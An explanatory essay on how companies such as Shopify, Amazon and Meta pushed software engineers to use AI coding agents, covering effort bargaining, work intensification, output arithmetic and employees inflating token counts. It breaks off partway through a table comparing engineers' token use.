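# AI and the Pressure to Produce: Work Expectations and Labour Relations in Technology Companies

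## What engineers are paid for, and who gets the time that AI saves

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain the programs that technology companies sell or run. Since 2025 many of their employers have told them to use artificial intelligence for this work and to produce more software, work longer hours or maintain the same output with a smaller team. Engineers, managers, unions and economists disagree about whether these demands are reasonable and who should benefit from the time AI saves.

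By mid-2026, nine in ten developers surveyed by JetBrains, which sells programming software, used AI coding agents at least once a week. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) cites this figure in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* and argues that software engineers were probably the first skilled professionals to rely on generative AI in their daily work.

### The effort bargain

An employment contract fixes a salary but leaves the amount of work it buys largely undefined. Employer and employee fill the gap with a largely unwritten understanding, which labour sociologists call the effort bargain. Behrend (1957) named the idea in *The Effort Bargain*. *The wage – work bargain* (Behrend, 1988) still traced disputes to contracts that do not clearly define effort or time.

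The sociologist W. Baldamus developed the idea in his 1961 book *Efficiency and Effort*. He called the employment contract "indeterminate" because the employer buys a person's capacity to work and must then turn that capacity into actual work. He assumed from the start that employers and workers hold unequal power. Korczynski, in *The Social Contract of Work*, concludes that order in any workplace amounts to "a temporary compromise" between them.

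Baldamus also explained why workers produce less than they could. According to the dictionary entry *effort bargaining*, field studies had shown that such restraint was typical, and he argued that it was rational because workers did not expect their average earnings to change much whatever they did. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who uses AI to finish the week's work on Thursday. If the salary won't change, telling the manager about the free Friday brings more work for the same pay.

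Groups of workers usually share these understandings, and often notice them only when someone breaks one. Korczynski gives the example of a car factory where a new supervisor banned music and stopped workers from doubling up on jobs. After three nights, frames began coming down the line with parts missing.

An engineer's employment terms define the expected work less tightly than a car worker's, since no assembly line sets the pace. Large technology companies typically pay a salary, an annual bonus and a grant of shares. Most American engineers are exempt employees, who are not entitled to overtime pay. Periodic performance reviews decide bonuses, promotion and often continued employment, and in them managers commonly judge "impact", meaning how much the engineer's work mattered to the product or the company. The shares usually pass to the engineer in instalments over several years, so anyone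 who leaves early gives some up. The value of the shares depends on a stock price that one person can barely influence.

There is a good case for not paying engineers by the hour. Design decisions have no sensible hourly price, and an engineer who solves a hard problem in an afternoon doesn't have to look busy for the rest of the week. But an employer can also raise the standard for a good year without changing the contract.

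### What coding agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps from a written instruction. Suppose an engineer asks one to fix a payment page that rejects valid cards. The agent searches the company's code for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, and uses any error messages to revise its edits until the tests pass or it gets stuck. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before accepting.

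These systems process text in tokens, small pieces that may be a short word or a fragment of a long one. Suppliers bill by the number of tokens that go in and come out. An agent rereads files and error messages at each step, so fixing one bug can use far more tokens than asking a chatbot a question. An employer can see from the token count how heavily each engineer uses the tools, but not whether the software got better.

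With AI tools, engineers' effort shifts from writing code to directing and checking it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a study of developers' productivity with generative AI, developers described spending less time coding and more time prompting, verifying and fixing. Some also spent more time on review because their teammates had adopted the tools. Srinivasa Desikan cites Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, who can run four agents at once on four different problems and is worn out by about 11 a.m.

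### Working faster, working longer and doing more kinds of task

An engineer can get more done by working faster, for example by reviewing six pull requests in the time four used to take, or by working longer, for example by staying until eight in the evening to review all six. The job can also widen to include tasks that designers and support staff used to do, such as designing screens and answering customers' complaints.

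Economists and sociologists reserve the term work intensification for a rise in the pace, effort or number of tasks that each hour of work demands. Green (2002), in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*, defines it as an increase in "the proportion of effective labor performed for each hour of work". When a job expands, the added tasks intensify work if they fill pauses in the day and lengthen it if they run into the evening, but a timesheet would record only the longer hours.

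Green's explanation depends on those pauses. He argues that much recent technology has been "effort-biased", meaning that it raises the output of people who work hard more than the output of people who do not. His clearest example is call-centre software, which puts through each call straight after the last and lets managers measure the rate precisely. Coding agents plausibly have the same effect. An engineer who used to get a few minutes' rest while a program compiled or a test ran can now spend those minutes supervising another agent.

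Work was intensifying long before these tools appeared. In Green's British surveys, the share of private-sector workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32% in 1992 to 38% in 1997, then levelled off. Intensification later resumed. *Work Intensity in Britain* (Green, Felstead and colleagues) found that 31% of workers in 2017 had jobs that required very high speed most or all of the time, up four percentage points from 2012. *Working still harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) accounts for about half of the rise from 2001 to 2017 with measures of effort-biased technology and organisation, the growing need to learn new things, and self-employment. The rest remains unexplained even with detailed survey data, which is a reason for caution about blaming any single technology.

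The best evidence on working hours comes from outside the technology industry. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. Moving from an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure scale to one three quarters of the way up was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. After the release of ChatGPT, the same step was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours. The scores measure what AI could do in a job, not whether a given person used it. The main sample also leaves out technology companies, so the study does not show what has happened to software engineers' hours.

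### How competition reaches one engineer

Suppose a company plans to release a feature in the autumn, but a rival releases the same feature in March. The company's executives suspect that the rival's engineers are making better use of AI. They may be wrong, but they act anyway because customers and investors can leave before anyone finds out.

Employees often first hear about the pressure to produce more in a memo or a speech. In July 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a staff meeting that companies normally respond to extraordinary investment by hiring heavily, but that this time "we have to accomplish more" by using AI to raise productivity. Pavithran's *Sundar Pichai to Google teams* quotes him from a recording obtained by CNBC and connects his remarks to growing global competition. Slashdot's *Google Execs Say Employees Have To 'Be More AI-Savvy'*, which includes a longer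 extract from CNBC's report, adds that Google was looking for ways to cut costs.

A speech about AI has little force until it affects employees' ratings. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software vendor Adaptavist. In the survey, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance measure, 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 52% said they used it more than they needed to in order to meet expectations. These are impressions collected by a vendor, so they are better evidence of the pressure developers feel than of what their performance reviews measure. Employers also differ in what they grade. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast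 grades staff on AI but gives no credit for time saved. An engineer under such a rule has little reason to report free time and some reason to fill it with more work.

The manager may then shorten the deadline. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, one participant said their bosses had decided that everything now went faster, "so they're giving me more work to do in less time." Or the manager may keep the deadline and shrink the team, perhaps by not replacing people who leave. *At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on developers' well-being, describes organisations that raise productivity expectations while cutting headcount and entry-level roles, though it offers this as an observation, without figures.

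The possibility of dismissal underlies all of these. In the Adaptavist survey, 37% of developers worried that they could lose their jobs if they did not use AI. This worry can change how engineers behave even at a company that has dismissed nobody, because they cannot know how their next review will go.

AI is only one source of the pressure. Cate (2026), in *Judgement > Output*, a post on an engineering management blog, says the harsher climate began when near-zero interest rates ended and that AI made it worse. The pressure also falls unevenly. Willison chooses his own projects and hours, whereas a junior engineer in San Francisco, whom Srinivasa Desikan also cites, felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing his manager's instructions to Anthropic's coding agent.

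### Dividing eight hours

A hypothetical engineer works 40 hours a week, spending 16 on writing code and 24 on design, testing, meetings and reviewing colleagues' pull requests. If a coding agent halves the writing time to 8 hours and the other work still takes 24, the engineer can produce the same output in 32 hours.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If coding takes a share *p* of the week and the tool makes it *s* times as fast, the engineer's output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 2, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25, or 25%.

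An employer with ten such engineers can use that quarter in several ways. The table holds each engineer's salary constant and sets output, hourly pay and salary cost at 100 before the engineers start using the tool.

| Use of the gain | Engineers | Weekly hours each | Team output | Salary per hour worked | Salary cost per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
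| Shorter week at full pay | 10 | 32 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| More output in the same week | 10 | 40 | 125 | 100 | 80 |
| Smaller team | 8 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Order to double output | 10 | 64 | 200 | 62.5 | 50 |

With the shorter week, the engineers get the whole gain as free time. With 25% more output, their pay and hours stay the same, but each now spends 10 hours a week on code and 30 on everything else. Engineers on the smaller team split their hours the same way, and two people have lost their jobs.

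Doubling output would take 64 hours, 16 for coding and 48 for other work. Even if a tool wrote the code instantly, the other 48 hours would remain. To fit the work into 40 hours, the engineers would have to halve the time they spend on design, discussion and checking for each change. Checking is the most likely to be cut, because the harm from a hurried review isn't visible until something breaks.

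Some of the example's assumptions favour the tool. One is that the agent's code needs no extra checking. If checking added 4 hours, the old output would take 36 hours and the gain would shrink to about 11%; if it added 8, there would be no gain. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* found that reviewing plausible but faulty AI code took longer than writing the feature from scratch. The example also leaves out the cost of tokens and assumes that the extra software is worth as much as the old. Cate doubts the last assumption, because the cost of building things used to give colleagues an easy way to turn down poor ideas.

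By contrast, the assumption that the other 24 hours all grow with output understates the gain, since a company-wide meeting lasts an hour however much code anyone writes. If half of those hours were fixed, the same 40-hour week would yield 40% more output, and doubling output would take 52 hours.

None of these adjustments determines which row of the table a company ends up in. The tool and the engineers' skill are the same in every row, and only the division of the gain differs. How the gain is divided is a matter of labour relations, in which employers and workers settle pay, effort and job security according to the power each side has.

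Employers have serious reasons for wanting the time AI saves to go into more output. They pay for the tools and bear the loss if the tools underperform. A company that gave its staff every Friday off could lose customers to a rival that used those hours to ship sooner or charge less, and its engineers' shares would then lose value too. Competition can also prevent employers from keeping the gain. Jiang and colleagues found that the working day lengthened most where a few employers dominate local hiring and where firms compete hard for customers, who then get much of the benefit through lower prices and better products.

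Workers object that they agreed to a salary for one amount of effort and now supply more. Willison (2026), in *The AI Vampire*, quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who imagines the only person at a company who uses AI, working eight hours a day at ten times the old productivity. In this scenario, the employer captures all of the value, and the worker ends up exhausted and unpopular. Yegge finds that he can keep up the pace of working with AI agents for only a few hours at a time, which suggests that AI removes the easier hours of work and leaves the harder ones.

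Even people with no boss may not take the time AI saves as leisure. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, considers a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. Being richer encourages the programmer to work less, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off now means giving up five times as much income, which encourages the programmer to work more, and this is the substitution effect. Both effects are weaker and slower for a salaried engineer, because an extra hour of work raises pay only through a later bonus, promotion or grant of shares.

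In a policy paper of April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments encourage employers and unions to test a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, in trials that "hold output and service levels constant", as quoted by NDTV. The paper also called for higher taxes on capital, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), its page introducing the paper, OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The trials would depend on employers and unions agreeing to run them, and few American software engineers belong to a union.

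## Shopify's 2025 memo and the spread of compulsory AI use

In late March 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, sent his staff a memo that made using AI a basic requirement of every job. Lütke also told teams to show why AI could not do their work before they asked for more people. He posted the memo on X in April because, he wrote, it was already leaking. Fortune (2025) took the memo as a sign that AI skills were becoming a core job requirement. Over the following year several larger technology companies introduced AI mandates, which are rules requiring staff to use AI tools in their work.

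### What Lütke asked for

In the summer of 2024, Lütke used AI agents to prepare a talk to staff and invited everyone to tinker with the tools. In the 2025 memo, he called that invitation "too much of a suggestion" and argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot. He wrote that anyone was welcome to try opting out, but that he could not see it working.

Lütke wanted AI to dominate the prototype stage of every project, when a team builds a rough version to learn from. Developers already had the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and staff swapped prompts in chat channels. He promised time for AI in the monthly business reviews but otherwise expected people to teach themselves. The rules also applied to him and the other executives.

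To check compliance, Shopify added questions about AI use to its performance and peer review questionnaires. Colleagues who answer them can judge whether someone uses AI well. Lütke set no minimum amount of use and named no penalty, so the consequences of refusing would come through a poor review.

A manager whose team has too much work would ordinarily ask for another engineer by pointing to the backlog. Shopify's hiring rule also requires the manager to show why AI couldn't clear it. This is hard to prove because the tools improve every few months, and a manager who tries may look like someone who hasn't learned to use them. Until the team can hire, its existing members do the extra work.

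Lütke also described Shopify as a "red queen race", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. In a company growing by 20–40% a year, he wrote, everyone must improve by at least that much each year "just to re-qualify". He added that, with AI, this did not sound terribly ambitious. If improvement means output, the same salary buys more work every year. At 30% a year, an engineer would have to produce 69% more after two years. The hypothetical engineer who spends 40% of the week writing code could gain at most 67% from faster coding, so AI would have to speed up the other work too.

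### The case for making AI compulsory

Employers mostly justify compulsory AI use by pointing to competition. Pichai, for example, told Google's staff that rivals were already using AI internally, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. Even an executive who doubts the tools has reason to take this argument seriously. If the tools work, a company that waits a year for good evidence starts a year behind rivals whose staff have been practising. A company that adopts tools that turn out not to work wastes some licences and some of its engineers' time.

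The reason to require AI use rather than encourage it is that using it well takes practice. Lütke suspected that many people write one prompt, get a poor answer and give up. An engineer who persists may be slower for several weeks and get a worse performance review as a result, while the company gets much of the later gain. Engineers left to decide for themselves will therefore practise less than the company would like. A rule that covers everyone can make a slow start normal, if managers allow for it.

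Evidence also suggests that access to AI tools alone does not change habits. Deloitte, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders for a 2026 report. Recruiting News Network reports that access had grown by 50% in a year, but fewer than 60% of employees with access used the tools in their daily work. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that Meta's internal surveys found many engineers were not using the available tools consistently.

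However, some people who don't use an AI tool have judged its usefulness correctly. Meta employees told reporters that grading AI use felt like micromanagement and penalised specialists whose work the tools suited badly. The research firm Forrester, in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI*, advised employers to be "judicious, not reflexive" about AI, though it praised Lütke's request that staff share what they learn. The potential gains are also uncertain. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's order to double output, credible evidence supports much smaller gains than industry leaders promise. Employees' need for practice justifies a trial period with time to learn, but it doesn't justify grading them on use once they know what the tools can do.

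### How other companies enforced it

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went furthest. After the company bought Copilot and Cursor licences for every engineer, some colleagues expected adoption to take several quarters. Armstrong gave the engineers until the end of the week to start using the tools and called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting to explain why. Some had just returned from a trip, but others had no good reason, "and they got fired", he said on a podcast in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

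Coinbase's deadline only required engineers to set up the tools, which they could do without finding them useful. *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company also aimed to raise the share of its new code produced by AI from 33% to 50% by the end of September. It held monthly training sessions as well, according to Particle.news. In May 2026 Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, and Armstrong said AI now let engineers finish in days what used to take longer (Fortune, 2026). Any engineers who lost their jobs had presumably been using the tools.

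In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, emailed managers that using AI was "no longer optional". She told them to include it in their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance, according to HR Grapevine (2025). *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) reports that the company was also considering a formal measure of AI use for the next year's reviews. Liuson's email left each manager to decide how refusing to use AI would affect an employee's review. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, since it sells AI tools and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot.

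Some engineers responded by using more AI than they needed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes one at Microsoft who inflated their token count to avoid looking like a low user. Microsoft later limited what engineers could spend on AI and told them maximum use was not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'*.

At Google, the expectation to use AI grew team by team. Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* describes managers asking employees to demonstrate how they used AI after Pichai's staff meeting in July 2025. By early 2026, Google had written AI use into the job requirements of some software engineers and the role profiles of some non-technical staff. Two people in sales said they had to use tools that record calls and take notes, and some staff had informal weekly quotas. A Google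 spokesperson said managers could decide whether to count AI use in reviews, so whether refusing lowered an employee's rating might depend on their manager.

Meta had the most formal rule. In November 2025 its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and that the company would reward exceptional examples from 2025, according to HR Grapevine (2025). She defined such impact as improving one's own work or the team's. Meta also offered training and a game that awarded badges for AI milestones, and it tracked each team's adoption on dashboards.

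The rule mattered because ratings affected bonuses. In January 2026 Meta introduced a review system with four grades, each with its own multiplier for the basic bonus, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that top performers could receive bonuses of more than 200%. An employee who ignored AI therefore risked a smaller bonus as well as a slower promotion.

About two dozen Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over layoffs in May. According to *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*, they allege that Meta sorted staff into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled" and used data on AI use when choosing whom to dismiss. People on health or family leave say this put them at a disadvantage because they couldn't use AI tools while they were away. Meta denies the allegations and says it never used the labels to evaluate performance.

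In September 2026 Meta dropped the criterion, WIRED reports. Its new guidance asks for results that "can be supported by AI or other means", and the company told engineers it would not judge their impact by adoption dashboards or token counts. Some employees welcomed the freedom not to use AI where it made no sense, while others thought managers still wanted proof that they could use it well. By then, employees had spent months raising their usage numbers with prompts that some colleagues considered frivolous. Meta had also started rationing use, and Google had begun limiting the tokens available to Meta, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

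Amazon, Google and Meta are among the companies that measure their employees' AI use and in some cases count it in performance reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised by OODA Loop.

### Whether compulsion produces useful work

The largest study of who takes up these tools comes from inside Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, while it was introducing the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous fortnight than if none had. For someone who otherwise had a 10% chance of trying it, that would mean a chance of about 26%. The odds were 82%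 higher if the engineer's own manager used it.

Seeing others use a tool may therefore achieve some of what employers expect from a rule. But similar engineers tend to work together, so they may have taken up the tool for the same reasons without influencing one another. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also point out that managers who use the tool may be telling their engineers, explicitly or implicitly, to do the same. A manager's use raised by only 22% the odds that an engineer who tried Copilot CLI would keep using it regularly in the first two weeks. Engineers who had merged the most code before the rollout were more likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had more tasks that suited it.

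Those who adopted either agent in the first full week of January merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without it (plausible range 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain lasted through April. This supports the employers' belief that the tools can be worthwhile, although merged pull requests can vary widely in value and the researchers work for a company that sells these tools.

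The result is weaker evidence about mandates, because people who start in the first week are probably more enthusiastic than those who start when their employer requires it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason the gains in an earlier study of Cursor faded within months, as use spread beyond enthusiasts. A company that forces its last reluctant engineers to use an agent should not expect a 24% gain from them.

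In a large survey by Liang and colleagues, cited in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a main reason developers gave for declining coding assistants was that they felt they lost control over their code. They also complained that the output did not do what they needed. Training may help developers get better output, but a deadline like Coinbase's addresses neither complaint. Engineers who are responsible for code when it fails have good reason to want control over it.

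Researchers interviewed 54 developers for *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) and concluded that successful AI adoption depends on teams and employers as much as on individual initiative. Developers did well where they could experiment and fail, and where they got regular guidance suited to their work. The researchers describe a "Productivity Pressure Paradox", in which organisations expect gains from AI without investing in that support. Lütke's memo partly fits this description. He provided tools and asked employees to share what they learned, but he also raised the expected rate of improvement and left employees to learn on their own.

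Mandates do get people to open AI tools, as the Coinbase deadline shows. But that use is much weaker evidence of useful adoption, given how many developers in the Adaptavist survey admitted to overusing AI. None of these researchers compared teams under a mandate with similar teams that received training instead, so the case for support rests on interviews and correlations. A company could also reasonably combine mandates with support, as Coinbase and Meta tried to do.

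### What Shopify has reported since

Shopify kept spending on AI tools after the memo. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told First Round in 2025 that there was no quota or spending limit, and called an internal ranking of the heaviest spenders "a cool proxy for value". By December 2025, nearly all employees used AI tools daily, according to ZenML's *Building Production AI at Scale with Internal Tooling and Agent-Based Systems* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mikhail Parakhin, the chief technology officer.

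Parakhin attributed that month's surge to better models, according to 4o4-ai's report on the same interview. The memo was then about eight months old. It may have prepared staff to use the new models, but his account suggests that better tools did more than the rule to change how people worked.

The number of merged pull requests was growing by 30% a month, up from 10%. That rate more than doubles the number every three months, whereas Shopify's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 34% higher than a year earlier. Much of the extra code may have been small changes, or customers may not have benefited from it yet. Parakhin said AI-assisted engineering was now limited by code review rather than code generation, so the extra pull requests also gave engineers more to check.

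In May 2026 Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that AI wrote more than half of the company's code. He said an internal coding tool had helped it release over 300 products and features in the previous year without adding staff, according to Wealth Professional's *Shopify's strong quarter wasn't enough to save its stock* (2026). Shopify also credited AI for 34% revenue growth in the second quarter, as Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* reports. Lütke's memo had already described growth of 20–40% as normal, before its rules could have had any effect. Revenue also depends on merchants' sales and new AI features in Shopify's own products, so the 34% figure can't be used to measure what employees gained from using the tools.

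AI has also raised Shopify's costs. In November 2026 the company forecast that its fourth-quarter gross profit would grow more slowly than revenue, partly because of the computing needed for the AI features it sells to merchants, according to Morningstar's *Shopify Squeezed by AI Compute Costs, Pre-Holiday Infrastructure Buildout* (2026).

Jeff Hoffmeister, the chief financial officer, said in May that headcount had been "slightly down" for three consecutive years and that he did not expect this to change. The decline therefore began before Lütke's memo. The memo's hiring rule gave managers a new reason for Shopify's existing limit on staff and made the remaining employees responsible for finding the extra capacity.

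## Amazon's usage targets and the ranking of staff by AI use

In May 2025, soon after Lütke's memo became public, Amazon engineers described similar pressure to The New York Times. Three said that managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI over the previous year, and that Amazon had raised its output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One said his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier but still had to produce roughly the same amount of code, according to *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work* (2025), a reprint of the newspaper's report.

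### Higher goals for smaller teams

If half the team produces the same code, each engineer produces twice as much. Engineers at Amazon seem to have found some of the time for this by cutting back on work other than coding. One engineer said that website features that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within a few days. He could meet these deadlines only by using AI and holding fewer meetings to gather feedback and explore other ideas. A second engineer said her gains from AI were smaller.

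Using AI was technically optional, but the engineers said they had little choice if they wanted to meet the output goals, which affected their performance reviews. Output goals have an advantage over a rule like Shopify's because they let engineers choose their own tools, but engineers lose that choice when managers set goals nobody can reach without AI.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders that the company had to work faster because competitors would gain ground if it didn't give customers what they wanted "as quickly as possible". He also wrote that AI had saved Amazon the equivalent of 4,500 years of one developer's work upgrading old software, which few engineers enjoy doing. A spokesperson said the company regularly checked whether teams had enough staff and could add more.

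Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, agreed that losing such chores may benefit accomplished programmers. For inexperienced ones, he thought, the change could resemble the 19th-century move from craft work to factories. A complicated project used to take a month or two, and programmers had some slack because nobody could monitor them closely during that time. Now the employer can watch the whole process and "pile on more stuff". Katz was describing preliminary research, and three engineers can't represent all of Amazon's developers. But his account matches Green's explanation of why call-centre work became more intense.

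Amazon's engineers also had an example of automation in the company's own warehouses. Robots there bring shelves to the workers who pick out items, which raised the number each worker picks from dozens an hour to hundreds. The robots generally did not replace the pickers, but some pickers complained that the work was repetitive and physically taxing.

### The open letter

Many of the engineers had joined Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group that presses the company to cut its carbon emissions and had started to collect complaints about other matters. In November 2025 the group published an open letter to Jassy and his senior executives, accusing the company of forcing staff to use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". Jassy had said he expected to employ fewer people, in more exciting jobs. The signatories described higher expected output, shorter timelines,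 orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes and little investment in their careers.

They made three demands. The first was that Amazon run its data centres entirely on additional local renewable energy, publish a climate plan and stop building custom AI to help oil companies drill. The second was that it not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. The third was that it set up working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" over their organisations' goals, how or whether AI is used there, and any AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes.

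The last demand bears most directly on the effort bargain. A manager can ignore an engineer's complaint that a deadline is unrealistic, but a working group with real authority could change the deadline for everyone.

Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reported that more than 1,000 employees had signed the letter by early December. The group later counted 1,235, along with 4,034 supporters from outside the company. It listed the employees only by job title, from principal engineers to warehouse pickers and delivery drivers. Because the signatories are a tiny, self-selected part of Amazon's workforce, the letter is good evidence of the complaints but not of how many employees shared them.

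Amazon had already answered some of these complaints when the engineers spoke to the Times. It said that it saw AI as a way to augment engineers' expertise rather than replace it, that collaboration and experimentation remained critical, and that it was working to reduce its data centres' emissions.

### The weekly target and Kirorank

In the same month as the letter, Amazon steered its engineers towards Kiro, the AI coding tool it had released in July. The company would keep supporting the outside tools they already used but did not plan to add others, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon told engineers in the memo that their feedback helped to improve Kiro, so using it for their own work also benefited a product the company sells.

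Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, a figure that Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* attributes to the Financial Times. A developer can meet it with one prompt a week, so it is a poor guide to whether AI helps. It also gives developers no reason to run the tools all week.

Unlike a usage target, a ranking has no upper limit. A group of employees built Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro. *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that it was open to much of the company and that users could earn badges. Some employees responded by tokenmaxxing, or using as many tokens as possible, whether or not the work needs them, to look like heavy users of AI. They set agents to work on pointless tasks. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports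 that several used MeshClaw, an in-house system whose agents can release code, sort email and act in the messaging service Slack.

Amazon told staff that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, and its guidance discouraged managers from using them to measure performance. Several employees doubted this. "Managers are looking at it," one said, according to NeuronFeed. Amazon then restricted access to team-wide statistics so that employees could see only their own numbers, though the managers who rated them could still see those numbers too.

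The most specific evidence for the employees' doubts is 404 Media's report of an anonymous worker who cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday adds that the manager raised the worker's low use during a performance review. Amazon maintained that it neither required teams to use AI nor tracked individual usage as a performance metric, and that it monitored tokens to understand costs. One case doesn't show that Amazon broke its promise generally. But an engineer can't check the promise, because a manager who has seen a low number can write "slow to adapt" in a review without mentioning tokens. Inflating the count costs the engineer almost nothing, since Amazon pays for the computing, while an engineer with a low count might lose a bonus.

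In late May 2026 Amazon shut Kirorank down. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that its creators had "good intentions" but that the ranking had raised costs, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. The internal announcement gave a different reason, that the ranking had served its purpose because most people now used the tools. Amazon told reporters that Kirorank had never been a formal or approved tool.

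In March, after a run of severe outages on Amazon's shopping site, Treadwell wrote that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems, according to documents obtained by CNBC and reported by Fortune (2026). How much AI contributed to the outages is disputed. For part of the spring, Amazon's engineers could earn badges for using more AI while some of their AI-assisted changes faced extra checks.

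### Meta, Microsoft and Uber

Meta's best-known ranking, "Claudeonomics", also began with an employee and was named after Anthropic's model Claude. It used company data to track the token use of more than 85,000 staff, and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the recorded usage exceeded 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would cost $1.4 million.

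*‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, by Gergely, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, estimated that Meta's usage for the month would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. Meta probably gets a discount, but he thought the bill might still exceed $100 million. Engineers told him that many colleagues ran agents for little or no result and that people at the top of the list produced throwaway work. One long-serving engineer guessed that Meta wanted the records of this activity to train its next coding model.

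The employee took Claudeonomics down in April 2026, two days after The Information revealed it. Meta said it had not asked for the removal. It kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and "AI-driven impact" remained part of its performance reviews until September. Meta and Amazon could truthfully call the rankings unofficial because they had not commissioned them. But both were asking for more AI use at the time, so employees had reason to take the rankings seriously.

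Microsoft has had an internal dashboard of its heaviest AI users since January 2026. The top five included some of its most senior engineers, though they had generally written little code before, and the top 20 included vice-presidents, though they spent most of the day in meetings. The engineer there who admitted inflating their count told Gergely that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and had it build prototypes they meant to throw away. They also gave the agent tasks they could do faster by hand, and it failed at them.

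At the business software company Salesforce, engineers could see the minimum they were expected to spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, and could look up any colleague's total. Many found the average and spent slightly more. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising.

Heavy AI use can be expensive even when much of it produces code, as it was at Uber. The company gave engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and exhausted its AI tools budget for all of 2026 within four months. By then, 95% of its engineers used AI coding tools every month, AI generated 70% of the code they committed, and the tools cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, according to Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026). Huxiu estimates the total at $24 million, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month. Uber has not published the figure.

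Uber had earlier used rankings to encourage employees to adopt AI. *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg and TechCrunch, reports that in June 2026 Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI tool, with exceptions on request. If Huxiu's range is right, the limit affects only the heaviest users.

### Why a token count is a poor measure of work

Suppose four engineers each have to fix the same kind of bug. Tokens cost $5 per million.

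| Engineer | How the bug gets fixed | Tokens | Cost | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Lets the agent search widely, then has it build a prototype he throws away | 5,000,000 | $25 | 1 |
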